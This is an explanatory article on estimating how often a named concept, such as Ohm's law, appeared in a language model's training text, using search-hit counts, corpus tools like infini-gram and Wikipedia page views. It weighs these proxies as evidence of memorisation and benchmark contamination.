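# Web frequency of a named concept as a measure of memorisation and contamination in language-model benchmarks

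## What the measure is meant to show

The web frequency of a concept is the number of web pages that mention it by name. Researchers use this number to estimate roughly how often the concept appeared in a language model's training text, and then to judge whether a correct answer reflects more than rote memory. Anyone with a search engine can look up the number, but the estimate depends on several assumptions about search engines, training text and tests.

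A language model might correctly answer a physics question about Ohm's law but get one about the Righi–Leduc effect wrong. The first question asks for the current through a 4-ohm resistor with 12 volts across it. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so the answer is 3 amperes. The second asks about the temperature difference that appears across the width of a metal strip when heat flows along it in a magnetic field perpendicular to the strip. The model may have answered only the first correctly because Ohm's law is all over the web, in school notes, electronics forums and worked examples with those very numbers, while the Righi–Leduc effect appears mainly in specialist texts. Ohm's law is also easier, and that alone could explain the result.

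### Training text and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. After training on many passages that begin "Ohm's law states that", the model gives the usual continuation a higher probability.

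The training sets in Chang and Bergen's survey ran from about 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion. Developers usually then train models further on model answers and human preferences, which no web count reflects.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts. The model under test answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers against a reference. The grade for a question is c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i is the number of incorrect ones. Answers too vague to mark are not counted. Some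 benchmarks, and some of WikiProfile's questions, are multiple choice, and random guessing among four options scores about 25%.

A benchmark score does not show how the model reached its answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that tests which do not separate memorisation from generalisation may overstate what a system can safely do in real use.

### Why researchers turn to public counts

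The direct way to find out how often Ohm's law appeared in a model's training text would be to search that text. A few developers make something close to that possible, but the leading commercial ones do not. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, attribute the secrecy to competition and fear of liability. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that copyright suits have added to the incentive. The developer xAI has challenged California's disclosure law in court, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

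The new disclosure laws do not help much with counting. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the training data, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad categories without naming a dataset. The European Union's AI Act, enforced since August 2026, requires more detail. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names one public collection, the large web archive Common Crawl, and gives only the types of sites its own crawler visited.

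OpenAI is typical in this. For *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin examined the summaries then available. It found no provider that identified the specific websites it crawls, and most cited Common Crawl without saying which dated version they had used. Open projects do better. In the lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the Swiss model Apertus has an A for transparency and GPT-6 Astra has a C+. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found none that adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports.

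Concept frequency is how often a body of text, here the training text, mentions a named law, formula or concept. Researchers cannot measure it, so they measure a proxy instead. Some use a hit count, which is the number of results, usually an estimate, that a search engine reports for a query. Others use page views, the number of times people open a concept's Wikipedia article. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, uses monthly page views.

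Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning most clearly, in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*. The training data of models such as GPT-4 are secret, but developers trained those models at least partly on web text, so a fact that is common on the web was probably common in training. They searched Google for pages that contained both a label and its catalogue number, such as "kidney development" and GO:0001822 in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. Nobody can work out the number from the label, so if a model gives it correctly, the pair was almost certainly in its training data. Ohm's law is a harder case, because a model can work out an answer about a circuit even if that answer was not in its training data.

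*Normalized Google Distance of Multisets with Applications* (2013), which predates today's language models, assumes that Google's page counts, relative to the number of pages in its index, approximate how often people use a term. Researchers who apply web frequency to language models make the same assumption, and also assume that terms appear in roughly the same proportions in a company's private training data.

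### Five terms that come apart

Saying that a model "has seen Ohm's law" can mean several things. The weakest is familiarity, which is how much exposure the model has had to a name or topic, whether or not it has seen the test question. Course catalogues and biographies of Georg Ohm mention the law without giving the formula. A model that had read only such pages would be very familiar with the name but would not have learned the formula from them.

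Memorisation means storing a particular text or fact so as to be able to reproduce it, as opposed to deriving it. Definitions vary in strictness, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) collects several, most of which concern exact strings of text. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates two cases that matter here:

- Verbatim memorisation: given the opening of a training passage, the model continues it token for token.
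- Factual memorisation: the model can answer questions about a fact it met only in documents, in whatever words.

A model can memorise the formula for Ohm's law as a fact without being able to recite any textbook sentence about it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes generalisation, by contrast, as using patterns from the training data to produce new outputs. An example would be computing the current for a voltage and resistance that never appeared together on a training page.

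Recall is answering from what the model stored in training, without documents or search. Storage does not guarantee it. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded, or stored, if the model passes at least one test that reproduces the fact's original context, where passing means a grade above 0.5. They count it as known only if the model passes on every one of four questions that vary the wording and the direction of asking:

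encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for some q in the set of context tests
known: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in the set of questions

Here g(q) is the grade on question q. A model might complete a textbook sentence about Ohm's law but fail to name the law from a description. A model with no stored copy of the law can still recall that an ohm is one volt per ampere and use the units to get 3 amperes.

Contamination means that test questions or their answers appear in the training data, verbatim or close to it. A single forum post with the 12-volt question and its answer is enough, and a search for "Ohm's law" would miss the post if it never names the law. Millions of pages could also explain the law without containing the question. Contamination is a fact about the data, whereas *LogitTrace* (2025) treats memorisation as a behaviour of the model, in which some prompt leads it to give a text high probability,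 clearly above the alternatives. A model can train on a leaked question once and retain nothing. Researchers have separate tests for leaked questions, such as hiding an answer option and checking whether the model can restore it.

The last term, abstraction level, means either how general a concept is or how far a question about it is from the textbook statement. "State Ohm's law" requires only the textbook statement. The 12-volt problem is a step away from it. A question about whether a lamp obeys the law if doubling the voltage less than doubles its current is further away. All three questions have the same hit count because they concern the same named concept.

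### From a name to a verdict

Getting from a search for "Ohm's law" to the conclusion that a model has merely memorised it takes five links.

1. Name to hit count. The researcher searches for the name and takes the reported number as the number of pages that mention the concept. This link breaks if the engine's estimate is poor or the name matches the wrong pages, problems that *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) discusses for word counts in general.
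2. Hit count to training frequency. The researcher assumes that what is common on the web was common in training. Filtering, removal of duplicates, private archives and machine-written text can all break this link, and OpenAI reports using every one of them for GPT-6 Astra.
3. Training frequency to stored knowledge. More mentions should mean firmer storage, but this fails if most of the mentions never state the fact. The more relevant number is the effective mention frequency, the count of training documents that state the specific fact asked for and tie it to the name in the question.
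4. Stored knowledge to score. A model can fail to recall what it has stored, or it can earn the mark by reasoning, guessing or eliminating unlikely options.
5. Score to a verdict of memorisation. The verdict fails if a confounder, a third factor that influences both frequency and accuracy, explains the pattern. Ohm's law is all over the web partly because it is simple enough to teach to children, and simplicity would raise the score by itself.

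OpenAI also says that it generates synthetic data for domains where specialised training data are comparatively scarce. If condensed-matter physics is one of them, the Righi–Leduc effect could be much better represented in the training data than on the web.

Failures in different links can distort the correlation between count and score in different directions. Random error in the hit counts tends to weaken it, so a real effect of frequency may look smaller than it is. A confounder can create a strong correlation even where rote memory played no part. Testers can partly check the fifth link with an altered law, a known formula changed so that reciting the original gives a wrong answer.

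### Rank correlation and logarithmic scales

Studies in this area usually report how closely frequency and accuracy rise together, most often using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the numbers and ignores their sizes. Suppose a researcher has hit counts for five concepts and a model's accuracy on a set of questions about each. All the figures here are invented.

| Concept | Hit count | Logarithm (base 10) | Accuracy | Rank by hits | Rank by accuracy |
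|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm's law | 10,000,000 | 7 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Hall effect | 1,000,000 | 6 | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Seebeck effect | 100,000 | 5 | 85% | 3 | 2 |
| Nernst effect | 10,000 | 4 | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| Righi–Leduc effect | 1,000 | 3 | 40% | 5 | 5 |

For each concept, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. Only the Hall and Seebeck effects have changed places, so the squares are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and they sum to 2. With n items and no ties, the coefficient is

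ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 that there is no consistent tendency either way. Five items are very few. Of the 120 possible orders of accuracy, 5 would give 0.9 or higher, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time.

Hit counts also span an enormous range, so researchers often plot them on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis, Ohm's law would sit at the far right and the other four would crowd together at the left. On a logarithmic axis, all five are evenly spaced, since the logarithms in the table run from 3 to 7 in equal steps, and the step from 1,000 pages to 10,000 takes up as much room as the step from 1 million to 10 million. A straight line on such a plot means that every tenfold increase in pages goes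 with the same gain in accuracy, which is 13 percentage points for the best-fitting line in this example. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add one to every count first.

The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, is 0.62 for these five concepts with the raw counts and 0.94 with their logarithms. Spearman's coefficient is 0.9 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the values, which taking logarithms doesn't change.

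If a physics teacher ranked the same five concepts from easiest to hardest and their order matched that of the hit counts, ease would also correlate with accuracy at 0.9. No calculation on these five rows could then separate the effect of frequency from the effect of difficulty.

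## How a search-hit count is obtained and where it goes wrong

The hit count for a concept such as "Ohm's law" depends on the wording of the query, the search engine, how the query is submitted and the day, so typing the name into a search box is not enough to get a count that another researcher could reproduce.

### Choosing and sending the query

Search engines match words, so the researcher must list the words that people use for the concept. *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams* (Keller and Lapata, 2003) counted word pairs by searching for every combination of verb form, article and singular or plural noun, then adding up the hit counts. The pair "fulfil" and "obligation" took 36 queries. A list for Ohm's law would include "Ohms law" and "law of Ohm", plus "loi d'Ohm" if the model was trained on French.

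Some laws and effects have several unrelated names. For example, physicists also call the Righi–Leduc effect the thermal Hall effect. If 1,000 pages use the first name and 5,000 use the second (invented figures), adding the two counts includes any page with both names twice, and the true total is between 5,000 and 6,000. A single search for the two names joined by OR should count each page once, but Cilibrasi and Vitányi warn in *The Google Similarity Distance* that Google's counts were especially inaccurate for OR queries.

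Putting a search in quotation marks requests an exact phrase match. In *Intriguing behavior when testing the impact of quotation marks usage*, Ileanu, Ausloos and colleagues (2018) searched Google for 169 heads of state, using strings such as "Ram Baran Yadav president of Nepal". The mean count fell from 1,119,695 without quotation marks to 14,734 with them. The order also changed, which matters for a rank correlation. Adding the marks changed the top three from the presidents of the United States, Russia and China to the leaders of Palestine, Iran and Morocco. Part of the drop in counts came from the long phrase, since few people write a name and title in exactly that form. Quotation marks are clearly right for a short fixed name like "Hall effect", because without them a page about the effect of carpets in a concert hall could match.

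The researcher can also restrict the search to one language or one website. *Hit count estimate variability for website-specific queries*, by Font Julian, Ontalba and Orduña, gives the example of "site:nasa.gov", which returns only pages from NASA's site. In *Googleology is Bad Science* (2007), Kilgarriff found that adding a filter sometimes raised the count, although it should only lower the count or leave it unchanged. Six Google searches for the German word "Stirn" (forehead), with different filters, gave counts between 620,000 and 3,380,000.

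A study of more than a few dozen concepts usually automates its queries through the search company's programming interface (API), whose counts can differ greatly from the search page's. Kilgarriff found that many API counts were one-eighteenth of those in the browser. In a 2009 forum thread, *Ajax Search API 'estimatedResultCount' wrong answer*, the user AndreasKruegerDe reported website counts up to about ten times higher than the API's, and sometimes lower. xkcd's *Trochee Chart* (2011), a blog post about a chart of phrase counts, describes the API's numbers as roughly accurate, in contrast to the search page's. Because the discrepancy Kilgarriff found affected only some words, rather than all counts equally, it could change the order of the concepts, so a study needs to use either the API or the search page throughout.

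The record should include the exact queries, the engine and its country version, the settings and the date. Ileanu and colleagues ran all their searches within 12 hours to limit the effect of changes in the index. The date also matters when studying a language model, because the model cannot have learned from pages that appeared after its developer collected the training text.

The last step is to take the logarithm of the count. Zero has no logarithm, so Keller and Lapata replaced each count of zero with 0.5, which has a base-10 logarithm of −0.30, to keep the word pairs for which they found no pages.

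### Why engines report estimates

*Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set*, a doctoral thesis by Preslav Nakov, explains how the estimates probably arise. A search engine keeps an index, a set of lists showing which pages contain each word, and spreads it over many machines. Most users want ten good results quickly, and an exact total would take more computing time for little benefit. So the engine can stop once it has enough results and extrapolate the total from the part of the index it has searched. In the simplest version, an engine that finds 10 matching pages in a thousandth of its index would report 10,000.

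The extrapolation can be very inaccurate. Google reported 10,200 results for the odd phrase "searches engines", but when Nakov paged through to the end he found only 340, so the estimate was 30 times too high. Nobody can run the same check on a common phrase, because the engines he studied showed at most 1,000 results for any query.

Rounding distorts a hit count much less than the choice of search engine does. In June 2005, Google reported 397,000,000 pages for "cell", Yahoo 637,000,000 and MSN Search 60,219,609. Yahoo's count was more than ten times MSN's, whereas rounding Google's figure to the nearest million changes it by at most 0.13%.

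Estimates can also be logically inconsistent. Excluding a word from a query can raise the count, even though it can only remove pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google's Results Number Doesn't Make Sense To Searchers* (2010) quotes Matt Cutts of Google as explaining that excluding a word makes the engine go deeper into its lists for matches. The estimate is then based on a different sample. A deeper search does not always produce a more useful count. When Nakov requested 1,000 results instead of 10, which should have made the engines scan more of their indexes, the counts worked less well in his language experiments.

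Counts also change from day to day. Engines keep several copies of their index and update them at different times, so identical queries sent a minute apart can reach different copies. When Kilgarriff repeated 30 queries the next day, the count differed by more than 10% in 9 cases and by a factor of two in 6. Ileanu and colleagues, using Google in 2016, found a deviation of only about 1 in 1,000. These results are hard to reconcile unless Google's counts had become much steadier in the meantime, which would not necessarily make them accurate.

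The effect of an error in a hit count depends on how far apart the concepts' counts are. An error by a factor of two shifts a count by about 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Neighbouring concepts in the invented table of five effects are a full unit apart, so this error in one count would not change their order. An error by a factor of 30, or about 1.5 units, could swap two neighbours.

### What the query catches and misses

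Even an accurate count of matching pages may be a poor count of pages about the concept. Stokes' law, for instance, usually means the formula for the drag on a small sphere moving through a fluid, but physicists use the same name for a law about how sound fades in a fluid. Adding the word "sphere" to the query removes many of the pages about sound, but also some of the pages about drag. Other pages name the right concept without explaining it. Shops that sell Hall effect sensors and keyboards do this, so their pages add only to a model's familiarity with the name.

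Search engines match phrases imprecisely. Keller and Lapata noted that Google and AltaVista ignored punctuation and capital letters even inside quotation marks, so "hungry prey" matched a page on which one sentence ended with "hungry" and the next began with "Prey". Google also sometimes returned pages that did not contain the phrase, because the words appeared only in a link from another page. Search engines also count pages rather than occurrences, so a tutorial that mentions Ohm's law forty times adds one to the total, as does a page that mentions it once. This may be the least serious problem, since Keller and Lapata cite earlier work in which page counts and occurrence counts correlated highly on logarithmic scales.

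Copied pages also distort the count. Kilgarriff helped build a large collection of German web text and compared it before and after cleaning, which removed duplicates as well as menus, page headers and other debris. For a sample of German words, on average 5.3 times as many documents contained the word before cleaning as after. If 500 websites copy one explanation of Ohm's law, the hit count may rise by 500, while a model developer who removes duplicates may keep only one copy. Google's API has a setting that turns its duplicate filter on or off, so a careful study would report which it used.

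Formulas are especially hard to count. An engine that drops punctuation and symbols turns a query for Ohm's law, "V = IR", into a search for "V" next to "IR", which also matches text about infrared light. Many pages show the formula as an image, which a text search misses. Others write it as I = V/R, or with U for voltage, as German textbooks do. A researcher who wants to know how often the equation appears on the web therefore has no good query, and usually searches for the name "Ohm's law" instead.

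For rare phrases, researchers can correct the count by reading the results. Beltran (2021), in *Quantum Bose-Einstein Statistics for Indistinguishable Concepts in Human Language*, counted phrases such as "fourteen boys and one girl", which had 55 results. He used Google's verbatim mode, which stops the engine from matching related words, and the counts were small enough to check page by page. The same method could work for an obscure effect in physics, but not for Ohm's law, which has too many results to read.

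### Counting the name together with its answer

A researcher can get closer to the effective mention frequency by counting pages that contain both the name and the answer, rather than the name alone. Bombieri and colleagues did this with gene labels and catalogue numbers. Catalogue numbers hardly ever appear on a page except to identify a catalogue entry. But most answers are ordinary words, and two common words will appear together on many pages by chance.

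Cilibrasi and Vitányi's formula takes this into account. Let f(x) and f(y) be the numbers of pages containing each term, f(x, y) the number containing both, and N the number of pages in the index. Their measure, the Normalized Google Distance, is

NGD(x, y) = [max(log f(x), log f(y)) − log f(x, y)] / [log N − min(log f(x), log f(y))]

A value of 0 means the two terms always appear together. If they were unrelated, they would appear together by chance on about f(x) × f(y) / N pages. Substituting that number for f(x, y) makes the top of the fraction equal to the bottom, so the distance is 1.

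In their example, Google reported 46,700,000 pages for "horse", 12,200,000 for "rider" and 2,630,000 for both, out of 8,058,044,651 in total. With base-10 logarithms, the Google distance between the words is (7.669 − 6.420) / (9.906 − 7.086), or about 0.443. If the words were unrelated, about 71,000 pages would contain both by chance, so they appeared together about 37 times as often as expected. The logarithm of that ratio is an older measure, pointwise mutual information. In 2005 a contributor to *Query on the use of Google for corpus research*, a thread on a linguists' mailing list, complained that the press was celebrating the Google distance when linguists had used mutual information and similar measures for decades.

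For judging what a language model has read, the distance has a drawback. It measures how closely two terms are associated and largely discards how many pages contain them. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an index holds 10 billion pages:

| Name and answer | Pages with name | Pages with answer | Pages with both | Expected by chance | NGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm's law, "ampere" | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.67 |
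| Righi–Leduc effect, "temperature gradient" | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

The second pair is closer by the formula, but a model trained on this web could have encountered the first 2,500 times as often. Subtracting the chance figure from the joint count suits the purpose better, leaving about 900,000 pages for Ohm's law and 400 for the Righi–Leduc effect.

The formula also needs N, which search companies no longer publish. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, puts Google's index at tens of billions of pages and says Google does not release the exact number. Doubling N in the horse and rider example while keeping the three counts fixed lowers the distance from 0.443 to 0.400. The distance changes less when the counts grow along with the index. Cilibrasi and Vitányi got 0.460 when Google's index and the counts were both about half as large.

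Every version of the joint count includes pages regardless of what they say about the two terms. Cilibrasi and Vitányi point out that opposites such as "true" and "false" often come out as close. Similarly, a page that gives the wrong formula for Ohm's law, or warns students against that formula, counts as much as a page that gives the correct one.

### The linguists' debate on web counts

Linguists argued about these problems in the 2000s, well before anyone used hit counts to study language models. Keller and Lapata defended the use of web counts. They took 270 word pairs from the British National Corpus, a balanced collection of 100 million words, and compared the logarithms of their corpus and web counts. For Google, the Pearson correlation ranged from 0.72 for noun-noun pairs to 0.85 for adjective-noun pairs. Counts from a second corpus, of American news text, correlated no better with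 the British National Corpus counts, at 0.67 to 0.81.

The web counts also predicted how plausible people found the pairs better than the British corpus did, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.69 for Google against 0.49 to 0.57 for the corpus. They covered more of the rare pairs too. Of 90 noun pairs that never occurred in the British corpus, all but 5 had hits on Google, while 82 were missing from the 350-million-word news corpus.

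This is good evidence that web counts track real usage, but it does not carry over directly to named laws, because Keller and Lapata excluded proper nouns and rare nouns from their sample. They wanted words their volunteers would know. The Righi–Leduc effect would have been excluded both as a proper noun and as a rare term.

Their figures give a rough idea of how much even a decent proxy might understate a correlation. Suppose training frequency correlates with a model's accuracy at 0.6, and hit counts relate to accuracy only through training frequency. If hit counts track training frequency as well as they tracked the British corpus, they would correlate with accuracy at between 0.6 × 0.72 and 0.6 × 0.85, or roughly 0.43 to 0.51.

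Besides the drift and the disagreement between API and browser, Kilgarriff complained that search engines did not group the forms of a word, and that Google allowed only 1,000 automated queries per user per day. One verb-object pair took 36 queries, so the limit allowed 27 pairs a day. He thought researchers were becoming "googleologists", experts in the quirks of Google, when they should have been studying language. He wanted universities to download large parts of the web and count words in a fixed copy.

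Nakov tested how much the instability mattered in practice. His task was to decide which two words in a three-word compound belong together. In "health care reform", for example, the first two do, because the phrase means reform of health care. He compared 14 methods based on hit counts, using the same 244 compounds on several dates. One method, which he called concatenation triple, compares the counts for "healthcare reform" and "health carereform". With MSN Search, its accuracy was 74.68% on 4 May 2005 and 95.06% on 13 May. With Google, the accuracy of nine of the other methods varied by only about 1 to 4 percentage points over time.

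Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Nakov concluded that googleology was not bad science after all. That conclusion is fair for his task, although a shift of a few points would rarely reach significance with 244 compounds. The large differences came mainly from methods that relied on small counts. Results from MSN Search, which then gave unrounded counts, varied more than Google's, and Nakov suspected that Google's rounding hid small changes. This implies that, in work on language models, the least reliable counts are those for obscure effects, which researchers most need when comparing rare concepts with common ones.

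Later studies did not settle whether hit counts are reliable. Thelwall, in *Quantitative Comparisons of Search Engine Results*, sent 1,587 single-word searches to the APIs of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Live Search and found the estimates broadly consistent. *Investigation of the accuracy of search engine hit counts* (2009) followed the same three engines for 15 days and found that they produced estimates in very different ways. By the time Font Julian and colleagues reviewed the literature on counting a website's pages, some researchers had rejected search engines as a source of such data because of their imprecision, drift and uneven coverage.

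Whether a search-hit count is accurate enough depends on how it is used. Errors by a factor of two or three barely change the overall ranking of hundreds of words whose counts run from a thousand to a hundred million. They matter a great deal when an argument rests on a single count, such as the claim that a model cannot have memorised the Nernst effect because only 10,000 pages mention it.

### What is still available in 2026

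Hit counts have become harder to get. Google once showed the number at the top of every results page and later moved it behind a "Tools" button. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024) reports that Google had also tested removing it. Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, said that the count distracted ordinary users and that such counts "are really broad estimates". He recommended Google Trends to researchers, but it measures how often people search for a term, not how many pages contain it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Moving About Results Count Within Tools Menu* (2025) reports that Google was testing a further redesign in May 2025 that kept the count.

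Programmatic access to search engines is close to ending. Microsoft closed its public search APIs on 11 August 2025, and its *Bing Search API retirement* directs customers to a service that supplies web results to AI agents. Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* reports a complaint that developers cannot see the raw content in that service. Google's equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API, no longer accepts new customers, and Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* gives existing customers until 1 January 2027 to switch. Google's standard replacement covers at most 50 website domains, and anyone who wants to search the whole web must apply. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that Google has not published a price for whole-web search.

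Losing the API is a considerable setback for this kind of research. Schmalbach, in *Google's Custom Search API Has an Expiration Date*, lists the old terms as 100 free queries a day and $5 for each further 1,000, up to 10,000 a day. A researcher could count 500 concepts under four names each for about $10. Researchers can now either copy the numbers by hand or pay a company that collects Google's results pages. One such company, DataForSEO, explains in *Can I get the total number of results from Google?* that it passes on the count Google displays, so any errors in that count remain. Researchers who want to repeat an older study may no longer be able to obtain counts the same way.

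Text written by language models complicates any new count. A tutorial on Ohm's law that a model wrote last month adds a hit, but it comes from what models had already learned, so it can't explain how an earlier model learned the law. Such pages are probably more common for topics that people often ask models to write about, which would widen the gap in hits between common and rare concepts. The count can't measure this effect because it includes human-written and machine-written pages alike.

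Filtering by date helps a little. Google's API can limit a search to the past few weeks, months or years, so a researcher could count the pages from the past four years and subtract them from the total to get the number of older pages. Both counts would be estimates, and for a rare concept their errors could easily exceed the difference.

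## Corpus counts, page views and other substitutes for hit counts

Researchers can now count words in a fixed copy of web text, as Kilgarriff wanted, by searching several collections that developers use to train open language models. When the training text is secret, they instead use public measures of how well known a concept is, or the model's behaviour.

### Exact counts in open training text

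*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search tool that counts exact phrases in large text collections. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that starts there (all the text from that position to the end). All the suffixes beginning with "Ohm's law" are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 42 steps even for 4.6 trillion positions. The count is the number of entries from the first to the last.

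In an example from *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the infini-gram tool, "University of Washington" occurs exactly 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Repeating the query gives the same count. Unlike a hit count, this count includes every occurrence in a document.

The tool can also count how often a name appears near its answer, by default within 100 tokens. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, it checks a random 50,000 and estimates the total, which works badly for rare pairings. If 10 of a million documents mentioning Ohm's law also give a particular fact, a sample of 50,000 would contain 0.5 of them on average, and the estimate would be zero more often than not. Raising the limit to its maximum of 500,000 helps. Another type of query lists the tokens that follow a phrase such as "Ohm's law states that", with their frequencies, which gives some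 idea of what the training text contains about the law.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrank the index from about six times the size of the text to 44% of it, which made searching raw web crawls practical, though searches are slower. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the online version covers seven crawls that Common Crawl made between January and July 2025. It matches characters exactly, so "Ohm's law" and "Ohm's Law" need separate queries, as does a version with a curly apostrophe.

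The choice of collection affects the count. "University of Washington" occurs 893,632 times in the January 2025 crawl and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text. That is about 98,000 occurrences per terabyte in the crawl and 192,000 in DCLM-baseline. Filtering probably favours some topics over others, so switching collections could change a rank correlation, whereas a uniform doubling would not.

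*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts documents rather than occurrences. Its index lists the documents that contain each word and accepts queries that combine terms with AND and OR. It covers the Pile, the training data for the open Pythia models, and C4, which Google used to train T5. Some of the collections only approximate a model's training data. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, for instance, so the tool searches an imitation of it.

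Even the right collection differs slightly from what a model processes, because training software cuts long documents into sequences of fixed length, which can separate a name from its answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted pairs of terms inside the actual training batches of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The batch counts rose by 0.94 for each additional document that *What's In My Big Data?* counted. This difference is small compared with the errors in search-engine estimates. Batch counts also show how often a pair had appeared by any given point in training.

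A third tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), starts from the model's answer and extends infini-gram to find passages in the training text that match it word for word. Ai2 (2025) offers the tool in its public chat interface, where users can open the matching documents. The announcement of a newer model, Olmo 3, describes the tool as integrated, and the blogger Simon Willison tried it with that model. The infini-gram documentation lists indexes of about 4.6 trillion tokens each for the earlier OLMo 2 models, but none for Olmo 3.

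All these tools depend on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on fragments of 7 tokens but much worse on fragments longer than 15, because each new name broke up the matching text. Formulas have the same problem when textbooks use different symbols. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) partly solves this problem by searching collections of similar size for near matches, allowing words to be added, dropped or replaced by words of similar meaning.

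Corpus counts require the training text but not access to the model. For GPT-6 Astra, a count in an open collection is still a proxy, though a more stable one than a hit count. Common Crawl document frequency, the number of documents in a crawl that mention the name, is a natural choice for such models because most developers draw on Common Crawl. The count includes pages that a developer later filtered out and misses everything from private archives. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this frequency to plan a benchmark of 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li then set each question's final level by which of six models could answer it, so the levels are not a measure of frequency.

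### Page views, language editions and search interest

Wikipedia page views are free to download and require no access to training data or models. However, they measure how often people read about a topic, while a language model learns from what people write, so researchers who use them assume that popular topics are also the ones with the most text.

The assumption holds reasonably well for news. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people, tools, events and other subjects. A judge model gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the question had not given away. For 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, recognition rose with the logarithm of page views in the first year. Peak views explained 34% of the variation between events, and the duration of interest explained only another 4.5%. Li and Shi interpret this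 as a sign that most documents naming an event appear when interest peaks, although they measured views, not documents.

Audience size predicts recognition by models less well for useful but little-discussed things. The website tuixue.online, which tracked appointments for US visas, had a peak audience of nearly a million, but only 39% of the models recognised it. A larger share recognised nanoGPT, a small open-source program with a far smaller audience. Li and Shi suggest that people told each other what the visa site did without writing down its name.

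Page views of physics articles have also been falling. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein, 2026) compares the academic years ending in 2023 and 2025. Views of the article on Coulomb's law fell by 20% in English, 54% in Italian and 66% in Hindi. In English, views of the article on torque fell by 42% while those for Maxwell's equations rose by 10%, so the ratio of Maxwell's equations views to torque views rose by a factor of 1.9. Ben-Zion and colleagues think students are turning to chatbots, which would change page views without changing the text earlier models were trained on. A study should therefore use views from before the model's training cutoff, preferably from whole years, because interest in physics follows the school calendar.

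The number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the concept is a cruder measure, because it does not account for how long the articles are or how many people read them. It indicates how widely known the concept is around the world, which may have little to do with how much English text mentions it.

Google Trends, which Google's search liaison recommended to researchers, reports search interest on a relative scale. Ben-Zion and colleagues give its formula. If n(t) is the number of searches for the topic in week t and N(t) is the number of all searches that week, the reported value is

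100 × [n(t) / N(t)] / [the highest value of n/N in the period]

Google Trends scales each separately queried topic to peak at 100. If Ohm's law drew 500,000 searches in its best week and the Nernst effect drew 500 in its best week, both would peak at 100, so values from separate queries cannot rank the two concepts. The series for rare topics also often drop to zero. Ben-Zion and colleagues excluded such topics, and the Righi–Leduc effect would probably be one of them. Google Trends has one advantage over a hit count, which is that its "topics" combine synonyms, misspellings and translations, so the researcher need not list them.

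### The probability a model assigns to a name

A model's own probabilities offer a measure of familiarity that bypasses the training text. The researcher gives the model a passage containing the name and records the probability it assigned to each token of the name. Perplexity combines these into one number. For a name of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

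If a model splits "Hall effect" into two tokens and assigns them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.25, the product is 0.0025. Its square root is 0.05, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 20. A lower perplexity means the name was easier to predict.

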